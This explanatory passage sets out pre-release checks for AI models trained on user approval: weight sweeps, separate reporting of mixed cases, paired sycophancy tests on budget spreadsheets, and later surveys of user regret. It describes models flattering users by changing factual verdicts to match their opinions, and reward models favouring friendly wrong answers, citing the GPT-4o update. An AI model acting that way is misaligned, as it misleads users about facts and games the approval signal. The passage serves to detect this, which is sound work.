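A safer policy is to leave a mixed rating out of only the calculation it would distort. The developer can omit the spreadsheet user's thumb rating from the loss for overall approval and still use their comments to train the scores for clarity and correctness. Ratings that are careless on every scale can be discarded entirely. In either case, the developer should count the removed ratings by topic and by kind of complaint. A filter that discards 5% of ratings overall but 40% of those mentioning errors would seriously distort the training data.

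### Checks before release

Developers still need to test the finished policy whichever of these methods they use, and the tests shouldn't depend only on the approval used to train it. Four checks cover different ways a mixed evaluation could mislead the developer.

The developer can vary the weight on user approval across otherwise identical versions, using weights of, say, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, as Meta did with hearts, and report the results for every aspect at each weight. If correctness falls steadily as the weight rises, the approval reward is probably responsible. The developer should also train a control version, missing from Meta's test, with the same weight on an unrelated reward.

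*Reporting mixed cases separately reveals declines that the overall figure can hide.* Suppose mixed cases make up a quarter of the test prompts. A new version raises the share of acceptable answers from 90% to 95% on the other prompts but lowers it from 60% to 50% on the mixed ones. The overall figure still rises, from 82.5% to 83.75%. With 400 mixed prompts for each version, the 10-point fall would have a margin of error of about 7 points. With 100, the margin would be about 14 points, and the developer couldn't be confident that performance on mixed cases had changed.

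The developer should choose the mixed prompts before training and compare the new version with the version that has no approval reward. Comparing it with the old answers that users complained about would be misleading, because those answers were unusually bad, partly by chance, and almost any new attempt would look better.

*Developers should test for sycophancy directly.* OpenAI had no such test when it approved the GPT-4o update. For the budget example, a tester could prepare 200 spreadsheets, half of them with an error, and ask about each one twice, once as a user who is sure the total is right and once as a user who is sure it is wrong. The spreadsheet is the same both times, so the model's verdict should be too. The tester should count wrong verdicts as well as changed ones, because a model that called every total wrong would never change its verdict but would be wrong about half the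 spreadsheets.

A related test is whether the reward model scores friendly wrong answers above good ones. A developer could insert errors into good answers, as in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, add a friendly opening to the altered versions, and count how often they score higher than the originals. People should first check a sample to confirm that the altered answers are invalid. In that paper's experiment, annotators confirmed this for 92% of 64 altered answers to difficult prompts, but only 59% of 32 altered pieces of creative writing.

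To check for later regret, the developer can randomly assign users to the old or new version and survey a sample of them after two weeks. The survey should ask whether they used the response, what happened, and whether they would want the same kind of answer again. If 400 people reply for each version, and 10% report regret with the old version and 16% with the new one, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of just under 5 points. Disappointed users may be less willing to reply, so the developer should compare the two versions' response rates. The survey delays the release, and two weeks is too short to reveal some consequences, such as a budget that fails at the end of the year.

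The developer should decide what would stop the release before seeing any results:

| Check | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|
| Weight on approval | Correctness or another essential aspect falls by more than the agreed margin as the weight rises |
| Mixed cases | These cases get worse by more than the margin, even if the overall average improves |
| Sycophancy | The model more often changes a factual verdict to match the user's opinion |
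| Later judgement | More users regret relying on the response, even if more of them approved at first |

Any one of these should be enough to block a release. If the developer combined them with the approval rate into one score, a large rise in thumbs up could outweigh a rise in regret, which would repeat the mistake of training on a single reward.

An inconclusive result should also delay a release. Suppose the developer will accept a fall of at most 3 points on the mixed cases, and the test finds a fall of 2 points with a margin of error of 7. The true change could be anything from a 9-point fall to a 5-point improvement. The test hasn't shown that the version is acceptable, even though the fall is not statistically significant, so the developer needs to test more cases.

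Strict rules cause false alarms. If the four checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of failing a harmless version, about 19% of harmless versions will fail at least one. The developer can repeat a failed check with new prompts or new users before abandoning the version, as long as they wait for the result before releasing it.
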